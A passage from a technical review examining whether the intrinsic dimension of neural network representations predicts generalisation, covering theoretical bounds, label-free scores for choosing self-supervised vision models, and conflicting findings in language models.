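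The step is weak because two upper bounds on one quantity need not be equal. With the paper's typical K of 10⁻⁴ for natural images, 1,750 examples and a dataset ID of 15, the equation gives a representation ID of 0.8. The condition K ≤ 1 also depends on the units of the pixels, because measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides K by 255. If K is 10⁻⁴, the closest images with different labels are 10,000 units apart, but two colour images of this size with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 388 apart. The published figures therefore seem to use a different pixel scale from the one the paper describes.

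The conclusion still holds for the true ID, because Schulte and Rügamer proved that a Lipschitz layer cannot raise it. Konz and Mazurowski found that the estimated ID of the last hidden layer was usually lower than that of the raw images, but this is not true of earlier layers. In a follow-up with the same datasets and architectures, *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024), they found that the highest estimate in any layer was roughly double the dataset's, and that the two had a correlation of 0.89.

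### A bound from embedding dimension and sensitivity

Yu and colleagues' paper on distributional convergence takes a different approach that does not require a perfect fit to the training data. It compares the representations of *n* sampled images with the full distribution they come from, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For a distribution of dimension *d*, this distance shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). *Local Intrinsic Dimensional Entropy* (2023) had earlier bounded error using local ID and Lipschitz constants at any layer.

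The labels are an obstacle, because they jump from one category to another. Yu and colleagues replace them with the Bayes predictor, the best possible prediction from the representation at layer *k*, which they assume varies smoothly. The average of a smooth function over two distributions can differ by at most its Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance. Their bound on the generalisation gap, leaving out terms that shrink as 1/√n, is

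gap ≲ S_k · C_k · n^(−1/(d_k + ε)) + 2M · E‖Y − F*_k‖

where

- d_k is the dimension of the representations at layer *k*, ε is an arbitrarily small positive number and C_k is a constant that depends on the distribution;
- S_k, the sensitivity, combines the Lipschitz constants of the rest of the network and of the Bayes predictor, each multiplied by a bound on the slope of the loss;
- M is the bound on the slope of the loss with respect to the Bayes predictor's output, and E‖Y − F*_k‖ is the average difference between the true labels and the Bayes predictor.

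The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest value gives the best guarantee. At the network's output, no further layers remain to amplify differences, and the network's own Lipschitz constant becomes 1. Yu and colleagues use this to explain why last-layer ID predicts performance so well, but it applies only to the output itself. At the last hidden layer, where researchers usually measure ID, S_k includes the output weights. The Bayes predictor's Lipschitz constant remains in the bound in both cases.

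The last term in the bound does not shrink with more data, even though the real gap tends to zero as the number of images grows for a fixed network. If the Bayes predictor assigns the correct category a probability of 90 per cent on average, the difference is 0.2 and the term is 0.4M.

A deeper problem is that the theorem covers a fixed network evaluated on images that did not influence it. In that case a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the gap without using dimension. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 images, the gap is below 0.013 with 95 per cent confidence, whereas n^(−1/d) at d = 12 is 0.46. The gap of interest is between training and test images, but the network has adapted to its training images, so their representations are not an independent sample. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and estimate dimension on held-out images, but they compute the training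 error on the training set. The argument still holds at the input layer, where *d* is again the ID of the data, because the distribution of the raw images does not depend on the network.

Their experiments show a trade-off more convincingly than the bound does. They trained a six-layer fully connected network while narrowing its third layer from 100 units to 10. That layer's ID fell steadily, but the generalisation gap did not, and an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the product of the weight matrices' largest stretching factors, rose. Many other things change when a layer becomes narrower, so the experiment does not prove that the larger Lipschitz constant cancelled the benefit of a lower ID.

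Yu and colleagues also measured the correlations at 13 layers of a ResNet-152, from layer 4 to layer 152. ID and Wasserstein distance were strongly correlated from the start. Each correlated only weakly with generalisation error in the early layers, but these correlations grew with depth and rose markedly after layer 140. Yu and colleagues plot the correlations without giving values, and the last layer is the only one they measured after layer 140. The pattern fits their theory, because later layers have fewer layers after them to distort the relation. It would also appear if ID followed error only because late layers separate the categories. They analysed a single network, so their results cannot show whether ID in late layers ranks different networks correctly.

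### True dimension in the theorems, estimates in the tests

The theorems use a dimension defined in the limit of ever smaller distances, but the estimates used in experiments can change in a different direction from it. The choice of estimator alone can change the prediction. Nakada and Imaizumi applied three estimators to CIFAR-10 images and got dimensions of 9, 26 and 28. With N = 50,000 training images, N^(−1/d) is 0.30 for d = 9 and 0.68 for d = 28.

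One defence is that the argument about distances depends only on how quickly the nearest training point gets closer over the range of sample sizes in use, not on the limit. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) defines ID this way, as the slope relating the average nearest-neighbour distance to the number of points. By that definition the thin rectangle described earlier is correctly one-dimensional at 1,000 points, because adding points shrinks the gaps as quickly as it would on a line.

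This defence also suggests a more direct test. The distance from each test image to its nearest training image in the last hidden layer and the size of the output weights are both easy to compute. If the theory is right, together they should predict test error across networks at least as well as estimated ID does, without anyone having to decide what the dimension is.

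## Choosing among self-supervised models without labels

Konz and Mazurowski's bound contains the dimension of a representation but no labels, so it suggests a way to compare networks when labels are missing. Such a comparison is most needed for self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images.

### Self-supervised training and linear probes

Many self-supervised methods are joint-embedding methods. They make two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the network to produce similar activations for both. A network could do this by giving every image the same activations, a failure called collapse, so each method needs a safeguard. VICReg adds penalties that keep the activations varied and uncorrelated. DINO trains a "student" network to match a slowly updated "teacher" and adjusts the teacher's outputs so that they can't all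 become the same. I-JEPA hides parts of an image and trains a network to predict the teacher's activations for the hidden parts.

Many of these methods train with a small extra network, the projector, and discard it afterwards. Later tasks use the projector's input, which corresponds to the last hidden layer's activations in an ordinary classifier.

The training loss is a poor guide to how useful those activations are. Researchers usually measure this with a linear probe. They freeze the network, pass labelled images through it and train a linear classifier on the activations. The classifier's accuracy on test images is the probe accuracy.

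Linear probing is slow and requires labels for every task. For a vision transformer with 303 million parameters, *IdEst* reports that training a linear probe on ImageNet took 113 minutes, while estimating the intrinsic dimension took 5. A reliable label-free score would help people choose among downloadable models and help developers tune training settings on unlabelled data.

### Comparing 33 finished models

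*IdEst*, by Julie Mordacq, Vicky Kalogeiton and Steve Oudot, proposes a label-free score, the minimum spanning tree (MST) dimension of a model's frozen features. The paper compares this score with probe accuracy for 33 pretrained models from 14 methods. Models with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, two large collections of wildlife photographs and the scene dataset SUN397. The Spearman correlation was about −0.8 and the Kendall correlation about −0.6. On ImageNet they were −0.74 and −0.55, so the model with the lower dimension was more accurate in about 78 per cent of pairs.

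The dimension measured on ImageNet images also correlated with accuracy on the wildlife collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But a single number per model gives the same ranking for every task, while the models' accuracy rankings differ between tasks. EVA01-g-14, an image–text model, is more accurate than Franca ViT-L on ImageNet (86.1 against 84.2 per cent) but less accurate on the 2018 wildlife collection (64.9 against 73.5 per cent).

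Model size is an obvious confounder here. The four standard versions of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, range from 22 million to about a billion parameters, and their ImageNet accuracy rises with size, from 80.4 to 86.2 per cent. *IdEst* does not report a correlation that controls for size.

Image–text models such as CLIP and EVA-CLIP, which learn to match photographs with captions, deviate most visibly from the trend. *IdEst* attributes this to the "cone effect", in which the image and text encoders place their outputs in separate narrow cones and the training objective preserves this misalignment, constraining the representations.

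The explanation is incomplete. The position of a cone cannot affect the MST dimension, because shifting every point by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. To affect the dimension, the constraint would have to change the shape of the cloud of image points, and the paper does not show how.

The group also followed VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA through training, and the dimension fell as probe accuracy rose. In one DINO run, the score was less informative for about the first ten epochs. As with the supervised checkpoints described earlier, any quantity that changes steadily during training would show a similar correlation with accuracy.

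### Three scores based on linear dimension

Earlier label-free scores use the spread of activations over linear directions. *α-ReQ*, from Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ*, assumes that the covariance eigenvalues follow a power law:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

The exponent α describes how quickly the eigenvalues of a representation's covariance matrix fall with rank. At α = 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and at α = 2 it is a hundredth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of eigenvalue and rank gives α, and the model with α closest to 1 should be the best. The idea comes partly from recordings of neurons responding to images, where α is about 1. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) reported that, under mild conditions, networks with α near 1 performed better on later tasks.

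RankMe, from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, is the effective rank defined earlier. With σₖ for the singular values of the matrix of activations,

RankMe = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ

If 100 singular values are equal and the rest are zero, RankMe is 100. A higher value should be better, because a linear classifier cannot produce outputs that vary in more directions than its input does. Garrido and colleagues tested 110 models from five methods. They call a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and recommend comparing only runs of the same method. Across the 33 models in *IdEst*, RankMe had a Spearman correlation of 0.49 with ImageNet accuracy. RankMe cannot exceed the layer's width, which is one reason it is a poor way to compare different architectures.

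LiDAR, from Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, is meant to ignore variation that is useless for the training task. It treats each image as a category of its own and the image's altered copies as the members of that category. It then compares Σ_b, the covariance between the averages of different images, with Σ_w, the covariance among copies of the same image:

Σ_lidar = Σ_w^(−1/2) · Σ_b · Σ_w^(−1/2)

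LiDAR is the exponential of the entropy of this matrix's normalised eigenvalues. A direction contributes little if altered copies of one image differ along it as much as different images do. Computing LiDAR requires the alterations used in training, which someone who has only the finished network may not know.

### Choosing among runs of one method

Picking the best settings for a single method is a harder test, because the runs share an architecture and a training set. *IdEst* trained networks with VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA, changing one setting at a time and trying five to seven values in most sweeps. For each sweep, the table gives the range of ImageNet probe accuracy and the accuracy of the network that each score would select, in per cent. The "all" rows pool the three sweeps.

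| Method | Setting varied | Worst to best | MST dimension | RankMe | α-ReQ | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | learning rate | 62.2–66.5 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| VICReg | weight decay | 37.5–69.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| VICReg | loss weight | 65.5–67.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 66.8 |
| VICReg | all | 37.5–69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.0 |
| DINO | learning rate | 63.6–69.1 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 |
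| DINO | student temperature | 48.4–67.8 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 58.6 | 65.6 |
| DINO | teacher temperature | 61.2–67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| DINO | all | 48.4–69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 65.5 |
| I-JEPA | learning rate | 61.9–66.4 | 66.4 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| I-JEPA | size of hidden blocks | 49.0–66.4 | 66.4 | 55.9 | 49.0 | 66.4 |
| I-JEPA | size of visible block | 61.3–66.5 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 66.0 |
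| I-JEPA | all | 49.0–66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 | 49.0 | 63.4 |

Among the I-JEPA networks, the one chosen by MST dimension had 66.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.5 for the best. Among VICReg networks trained with different learning rates, the chosen network was almost the worst. Across all the DINO settings, it was 3.6 points less accurate than the best.

Averaged over the nine single-setting sweeps, the network selected by the MST dimension was 1.7 points below the best, compared with 1.2 for LiDAR, 3.0 for RankMe and 7.3 for α-ReQ. The MST dimension did better than RankMe overall because of the I-JEPA sweeps. In the six VICReg and DINO sweeps, the networks it selected averaged 2.4 points below the best, compared with 1.2 for RankMe. RankMe did worse in two additional sweeps of DINO with a ResNet-50, and including them makes the two scores about equal on joint-embedding methods.

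Selecting by MST dimension picked the best network in three of the nine sweeps, while a random choice would pick it in just under two on average. It did avoid very poor networks, which is useful when a sweep contains one with an accuracy of 37.5 per cent. But the paper's claim that these choices are comparable to supervised selection is too generous for VICReg and DINO.

### Why a correlation across models can fail within a sweep

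Part of the problem is that networks in a sweep differ less than networks from different families. Suppose Pearson's correlation between ID and accuracy is *r* across a large set of models, and that the IDs within a sweep have *u* times the spread. If accuracy scatters around the same trend line as widely as before, the correlation within the sweep is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = −0.8 and u = 0.25, this gives −0.32. Runs within a sweep have much in common, so their scatter is probably smaller and the real drop may be less severe.

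The relationship between ID and accuracy can also differ within a sweep. Across finished models, larger size and more training data may lower ID and raise accuracy together. A sweep holds size and training data constant, and the remaining effect may go the other way. In Brown and colleagues' classifiers, ID kept falling under regularisation strong enough to hurt accuracy. Partial collapse, which makes different images hard to tell apart, could also lower the ID of a self-supervised network.

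Even a high rank correlation does not guarantee a good selection, because the correlation counts every pair of networks while selection depends only on the one with the most extreme score. Thilak and colleagues trained I-JEPA with 20 random combinations of settings. RankMe had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with probe accuracy, but the network with the highest RankMe had an accuracy of 53.4 per cent, compared with 69.0 for the best. LiDAR, calculated from the teacher network, had a similar correlation of 0.86 but selected a network with 66.9 per cent accuracy.

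LiDAR did better than RankMe in most of the other tests. In the final epoch of the VICReg runs, its Kendall correlation with accuracy was 0.81, against 0.21 for RankMe. When LiDAR was calculated from VICReg's wide projector output instead of the representation, the correlation was sometimes negative.

### High linear dimension with low intrinsic dimension

RankMe is higher when the points spread over many linear directions, and the MST dimension is lower when a few coordinates describe the points locally. Both can happen at once when the points lie on a curved manifold. The helix, for example, spans three linear dimensions but has an ID of one.

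A curve can fill far more than three. For an angle *t*, take the 100 coordinates

cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t

A single number, *t*, locates every point, so the ID is one. If *t* is spread evenly around the circle, all the coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so RankMe is 100.

This shape can suit a linear probe. A linear classifier that uses only the first two coordinates can divide the circle into at most two arcs, while one that uses all 100 can reproduce any two-class labelling that switches up to 100 times around the circle. The low ID also helps, because the gaps between training points on a curve shrink quickly as examples are added.

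An estimator needs enough points to detect the low ID. This curve is about 1,300 units long, and two random points on it are typically about 10 apart. A sample of 100 points would leave gaps of about 13 along the curve, so a point's nearest neighbours would usually lie on unrelated parts of it and the estimate would be much too high.

*IdEst* reports the same combination in practice: RankMe rose and the MST dimension fell as DINO trained. The paper suggests that good representations compress images onto a surface of few dimensions while spreading that surface over many directions. This also fits Yadav's finding that classifiers with a higher linear dimension tended to be more accurate.

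The scores conflict when a setting moves the linear dimension and the ID in the same direction. Random noise in every direction raises both, so RankMe improves and the MST score worsens. Collapse lowers both, so RankMe worsens and the MST score improves. The scores always conflict if the points lie on a flat surface with equal variance in each direction, because the linear dimension then equals the ID. In the VICReg learning-rate sweep, RankMe selected the best network and the MST dimension selected nearly the worst. When the setting was the size of I-JEPA's hidden blocks, the MST dimension did better than RankMe by 10.5 points. VICReg's loss directly encourages an even spread of variance, which may be why RankMe works well there.

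### Tests by other groups

In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) compared seven label-free scores on 260 vision models, using TwoNN to estimate ID. Of these models, 209 were supervised, 32 were self-supervised, and the rest combined both kinds of training. They measured accuracy with a linear classifier fitted to the frozen features by least squares.

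They also tested Self-Cluster, a score from *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023) that measures how much the activation vectors bunch together in direction. It is 0 if they spread evenly over a sphere and 1 if they all point the same way. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with accuracy, which should be negative for ID and Self-Cluster and positive for RankMe if the scores are useful.

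| Test images | ID, all 260 models | ID, 32 self-supervised | RankMe, 32 self-supervised | Self-Cluster, 32 self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.46 | +0.33 | −0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.69 | +0.23 | −0.81 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.88 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | −0.73 | +0.15 | −0.91 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | −0.52 | +0.41 | −0.63 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | +0.28 | +0.62 | −0.25 |

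Arputharaj and colleagues call ID the most reliable score overall, but for the self-supervised models alone, Self-Cluster had a stronger correlation on five of the six datasets. On EuroSAT, neither score's correlation was statistically significant. Self-Cluster gave almost no information about the supervised models, so its usefulness depends on how a model was trained.

The results also bear on the wider claim about test error because the study controls for model size, unlike the other comparisons of estimated ID. After controlling for log parameter count, the partial correlation between ID and accuracy was −0.67 on ImageNet, −0.66 on Flowers-102, −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and −0.21 on Food-101, and it disappeared on Places-365. Size therefore accounts for part of the relation on most datasets, but not on ImageNet, where the correlation was slightly stronger after the adjustment. The ImageNet result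 needs some caution because most of the models had ImageNet images in their training data.

The relation between ID and accuracy also varies with architecture. On ImageNet, lower ID was associated with higher accuracy within each of four families, with correlations of −0.64 for RegNets, −0.51 for vision transformers, −0.45 for ResNets and −0.44 for ConvNeXts. These correlations support the 2019 claim but are far weaker than its coefficient of 0.94. On four of the other five datasets, ID was not significantly correlated with accuracy among the ResNets.

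RankMe's correlation with accuracy was positive in all 24 combinations of family and dataset, and statistically significant in 23. Much of this correlation may reflect the width of the last layer. Dividing RankMe by the width changed the correlation among RegNets on CIFAR-100 from +0.90 to −0.54. α-ReQ was unstable because its correlation with accuracy on Flowers-102 changed sign depending on which eigenvalues were included in the fit.

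These models are also used for semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the segmentation performance of 16 self-supervised methods declined late in training, even as classification typically kept improving. Existing label-free scores, which mainly target whole-image tasks, correlated negatively with segmentation performance. No single score can track both tasks when performance on one rises while the other falls. Dai, Xu and colleagues therefore built a score for segmentation from the separation of clusters and the effective rank. Choosing checkpoints with it improved the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions by 3.0 per cent on average. The theory in *IdEst* does not cover segmentation.

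*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) provides the strictest test of monitoring during training. Kakati used LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method, to train a small vision transformer with 0.7 million parameters on images from a simplified simulator of particle showers. Three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy, determine each image apart from random grain. At each checkpoint, a linear readout from the frozen features measured how much of this information the network had kept.

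Kakati tracked 11 label-free signals, including TwoNN, RankMe and LiDAR. In nine of ten runs, the readout improved, then abruptly worsened and never returned to its peak. Eight of the signals, including those three, were better in the runs that declined than in those that did not. The checkpoint with the best RankMe always came after the decline had begun, and choosing it lowered the share of variance that the readout explained by a median of 0.21. Choosing by TwoNN also led to a checkpoint after the decline had begun in most of the declining runs, with about the same loss.

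Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did little better. At best, a detector applied to TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in 9 of 26 cases, and it also raised false alarms in six or seven of the 13 runs that did not decline.

The way the networks got worse may explain why a low ID was misleading. In nearly every case, they lost one combination of the three numbers and kept the others readable. A representation that drops one of three independent quantities needs fewer coordinates, so its lower ID would be mistaken for an improvement. The same problem affected Dong and colleagues' regression networks, whose errors grew when their representations had fewer dimensions than the targets.

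Kakati's evidence comes from one simulator and a reduced version of LeJEPA. A masked autoencoder trained on the same images did not decline. Kakati did not test the MST dimension.

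## Language models

Disputes about image classifiers mostly concern how strongly low ID correlates with low test error. For language models, even the direction of the correlation is disputed. Some studies link better results to lower ID and others to higher ID, sometimes for the same model.

### Which points make up the cloud

Unlike an image classifier, which produces one point per image in each layer, a language model produces one per token, so researchers have to choose which of these points to include in the point cloud.

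Most studies keep only the activations at the last token of each text. In a model that reads from left to right, only these activations can reflect the whole text, and the model uses them to predict what comes next. Ten thousand texts then give ten thousand points, and the estimated intrinsic dimension describes how the model's state varies from text to text.

Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, sample tokens from all positions in a large set of texts. For each token they find its 64 or 128 nearest neighbours in the sample, apply TwoNN to that neighbourhood, and average the results over all tokens. The sample can also be the tokens of a single text, as in *Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in LLMs*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

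These clouds behave differently inside the same model. Schulte and Rügamer note that in Llama, the tokens of a single text point in increasingly similar directions from layer to layer, whereas the last tokens of different texts do not. The true ID of all these clouds is zero, so only their estimates can differ.

"Generalisation" also has several meanings here. The closest equivalent of test error is next-token loss. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the actual next token, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8. Other studies use accuracy after fine-tuning, probe accuracy, or the share of questions answered correctly. None of these measures is the number of trainable parameters that Aghajanyan and colleagues also call intrinsic dimension.

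### Harder texts tend to have a higher ID

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, ran more than two dozen collections of text through three sizes of OPT. They estimated the ID of last-token representations with ESS, one of the two estimators that Binnie and colleagues rated good for high dimensions, and used the highest value across layers. They then fine-tuned the models on some of the collections. The table gives Spearman correlations with ID.

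| Model | Perplexity before tuning | Average perplexity during tuning | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Collections with a lower ID were easier to predict, both before and after tuning. The group read the last two columns as evidence that low ID makes a model quick to adapt, but neither column measures speed. Suppose tuning lowers perplexity from 10 to 9 on one collection and from 60 to 15 on another. The second improves far more, but its average perplexity is several times higher, so it counts as harder to adapt to.

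The comparison is between texts, not models, so, like the ID of raw images, it can't help an engineer choose a model. The range of IDs hardly changed with model size, although layer width doubled from each model to the next.

ID also depends on properties of the text that have little to do with difficulty. Across text collections, vocabulary size was positively correlated with ID in OPT-6.7b (0.50) but not with perplexity.

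Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, repeated the comparison for individual passages of up to 100 tokens in three open models. They estimated the ID around each passage's last token from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in a fixed set of 15,000 other passages. In the middle layer they examined, the Spearman correlation between ID and perplexity was 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.37 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.16 for Apertus-8B. In a late layer the correlations were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.12, and in an early layer all three were below 0.1 in absolute value.

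Forty-six simple descriptors, such as sentence length and the share of pronouns, explained 44 to 55 per cent of the variation in ID in the middle layers, so a passage's ID depends heavily on the kind of text. The passages came from the Pile, on which Pythia was trained, so Pythia's perplexity on them measures its fit to training text. However, ID was distributed similarly for passages from the Pile's test split.

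Higher ID also goes with worse performance on individual prompts and answers. The LessWrong summary reports that prompts with higher loss have tokens in higher-dimensional spaces. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, found that a model's wrong answers had a higher ID than its correct ones. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the TwoNN estimate was 10.1 for correct answers and 15.5 for wrong ones. The difference was smaller on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, with estimates of 16.2 and 17.8.

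Yin and colleagues used this difference to detect wrong answers. With Llama-2-7B and no examples in the prompt, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher ID than a randomly chosen correct one about 75 per cent of the time, averaged over four question sets. The best competing method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 69 per cent.

### Better models and the peak in the middle layers

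In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) compared OPT, Pythia, OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3. Each model has 32 layers of 4,096 units and between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three collections of text (novels, Wikipedia and the Pile) and applied Gride to the passages' last tokens.

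In every model the estimated ID rose to a peak and then fell. The peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the same peak in the middle layers with TwoNN on 100-word passages, and a second peak near the output in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

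Cheng, Doimo and colleagues give three reasons to connect the peak in intrinsic dimension with language ability. The peak was almost absent when the models read shuffled text, it grew during Pythia's training, and across the 15 pairings of model and text collection, a higher peak went with lower surprisal (Spearman correlation −0.46, p = 0.09). Surprisal was also lower when the peak came earlier, and this correlation was stronger (0.65, p = 0.01).

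The p-values treat the 15 pairings as independent, but the pairings contain only five models. With five independent points, a rank correlation would have to be perfect to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Surprisal also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and the five models do this differently.

Differences between the text collections could produce the −0.46 even if the models were equally good. All five models had their lowest peaks on the novels, which the group consider least like the models' training data. If the models also predict the novels worst, pooling the collections makes a low peak look like a sign of a bad model. The two oldest models, OPT and Pythia, had the highest peaks. Age is only a rough guide to quality, but this ranking gives little support to the idea that a high peak marks a better model.

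The correlation with peak position has a similar weakness, because OPT had by far the latest peak and accounts for three of the 15 points.

The group also trained linear probes on each layer to classify film reviews by sentiment and comments by toxicity. Accuracy levelled off within the ID peak, as did accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning, and stayed high in later layers, where the ID was lower. So this information first becomes easy to read in the peak, but a layer doesn't need a high ID to be useful.

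The effect of model size on ID is unclear. Among Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the larger ones had higher ID peaks, whereas larger ConvNeXts had a lower ID in the last hidden layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a TwoNN peak of about 19 to 22 in all six of its models, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048 units. Models that far apart in size usually differ clearly in how well they predict text, so a peak that varies this little could not be used to rank them by that ability.

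*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports that, in the last layer of Llama models answering multiple-choice questions, the relation between intrinsic dimension and generalisation has the same direction as in the 2019 claim.

A high peak and a low final value can both go with good performance, as they did in Brown and colleagues' image classifiers. Computing both values for the same set of language models would show whether the pattern holds for them too. However, Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because the model applies a normalisation step only there, which changes the activations drastically. Estimates made before and after that step are therefore not comparable.

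### Two opposite results for scrambled text

The two papers led by Emily Cheng report opposite effects of shuffling the words in Wikipedia text on the ID in OPT-6.7b. Shuffling raised the ID in the 2023 paper but made it much lower in the 2024 paper.

The studies used different estimators, passage lengths and methods of scrambling the text. The 2023 study shuffled the tokens within each passage, swapped each token for a fixed substitute, or replaced tokens at random. The 2024 study shuffled the entire collection and then cut it into passages, so every passage became a random mixture of common words.

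Of these differences, the estimator and the passage length are less likely causes. The 2023 rise generally held with estimators other than ESS, and the 2024 group got very similar results for Pythia and OPT when they lengthened the Pile passages to 128 tokens. Neither paper applied the other's shuffling method.

### Fine-tuning

Yin and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that ID rises as a language model improves. They trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions on 756 tasks with 200 examples each. Every 300 steps for 3,000 steps, they measured its accuracy on TriviaQA and on TydiQA, a reading-comprehension test, and estimated the average local ID using 500 neighbours.

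Accuracy and intrinsic dimension (ID) both tended to rise during training, but so do many quantities. The better evidence is that they also dipped together, at steps 600 and 1,800 on TriviaQA and at step 1,800 on TydiQA. Yin and colleagues suggest using ID to choose checkpoints, but they show the relation in plots without giving a correlation coefficient, and there are only three shared dips among 20 measurements.

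This result seems to conflict with their finding that, with the MLE estimator, correct TriviaQA answers had an average ID of 9.4 and wrong ones 12.4. If those values stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 40 to 50 per cent, the overall average would fall from 11.2 to 10.9. For the average to rise, instruction tuning must have raised the ID of individual answers by enough to outweigh the effect of higher accuracy.

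Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, looked for the same relation on eight tasks, including grammar, sentiment and multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B on 1,000 examples of each task for 15 epochs, and applied TwoNN to the last tokens of 5,000 validation prompts. ID sometimes fell at first and then generally rose. It did not reliably follow validation accuracy, and some large gains in accuracy came with a drop in ID.

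Ruppik and colleagues report the opposite of Yin and colleagues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words, on a set of dialogues. In the last hidden layer, the average local ID around tokens from held-out dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations, while for Wikipedia and Reddit text it changed by 0.1 or less. They propose as a rule of thumb that a falling local ID accompanies, and often precedes, better performance.

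They apply this rule to three problems in training:

- Overfitting: on an emotion-recognition task, the ID fell and then rose. They interpret the rise as a shift towards memorisation, as Ma and colleagues did for image classifiers with wrong labels.
- Stalled training: on a task that tracks what a user wants during a dialogue, the ID levelled off when the model stopped improving.
- Grokking: small transformers learned addition modulo 197 from between 10 and 50 per cent of all possible problems. Only those with more than 20 per cent learned the rule within 60,000 steps, and in those runs the ID of the training examples dropped.

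As in Brown and colleagues' grokking runs, the drop came just as validation accuracy began to rise, so it gave no advance warning.

Overfitting may explain part of the conflict over fine-tuning. Janapati and Ji trained their models for 15 epochs and observed that they tended to overfit after about four. Ruppik and colleagues would expect such runs to show an early fall in ID followed by a long rise. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the ID of Llama-3-8B kept growing as its training accuracy improved and its validation accuracy levelled off.

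This doesn't explain Yin and colleagues' result, because accuracy improved in their runs while the intrinsic dimension rose. They trained on hundreds of different tasks and suggest that the rise reflects richer representations. Training the same model separately on a single task and on many tasks, for the same number of steps, would test this.

### Prompts with worked examples

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Janapati and Ji compared this with fine-tuning in four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this time stopping the fine-tuning after four epochs. They averaged the ID over all layers. The accuracies in the table are simple averages of their published figures for the eight tasks.

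| Method | Average accuracy | ID compared with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no examples | 50.0% | – |
| Five examples in the prompt | 60.4% | Higher |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 61.8% | Higher |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 72.0% | About the same |

Adding examples raised both ID and accuracy, but fine-tuning raised accuracy twice as much and left ID almost unchanged. No single relation between ID and accuracy fits all four rows.

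Within the prompting method, ID may still be useful. It rose with the number of examples up to about five or ten and then levelled off or fell. In five of six experiments, the number of examples with the highest ID also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy. Janapati and Ji suggest using the ID peak to decide how many examples to include, which would keep prompts short.

Part of the rise may come from the examples. Each prompt contained its own random selection, so the last token's activations could vary with the examples as well as with the question. Janapati and Ji found that reusing examples across prompts did not cause the levelling-off. Giving every prompt the same examples would show how much of the initial rise is due to random selection.

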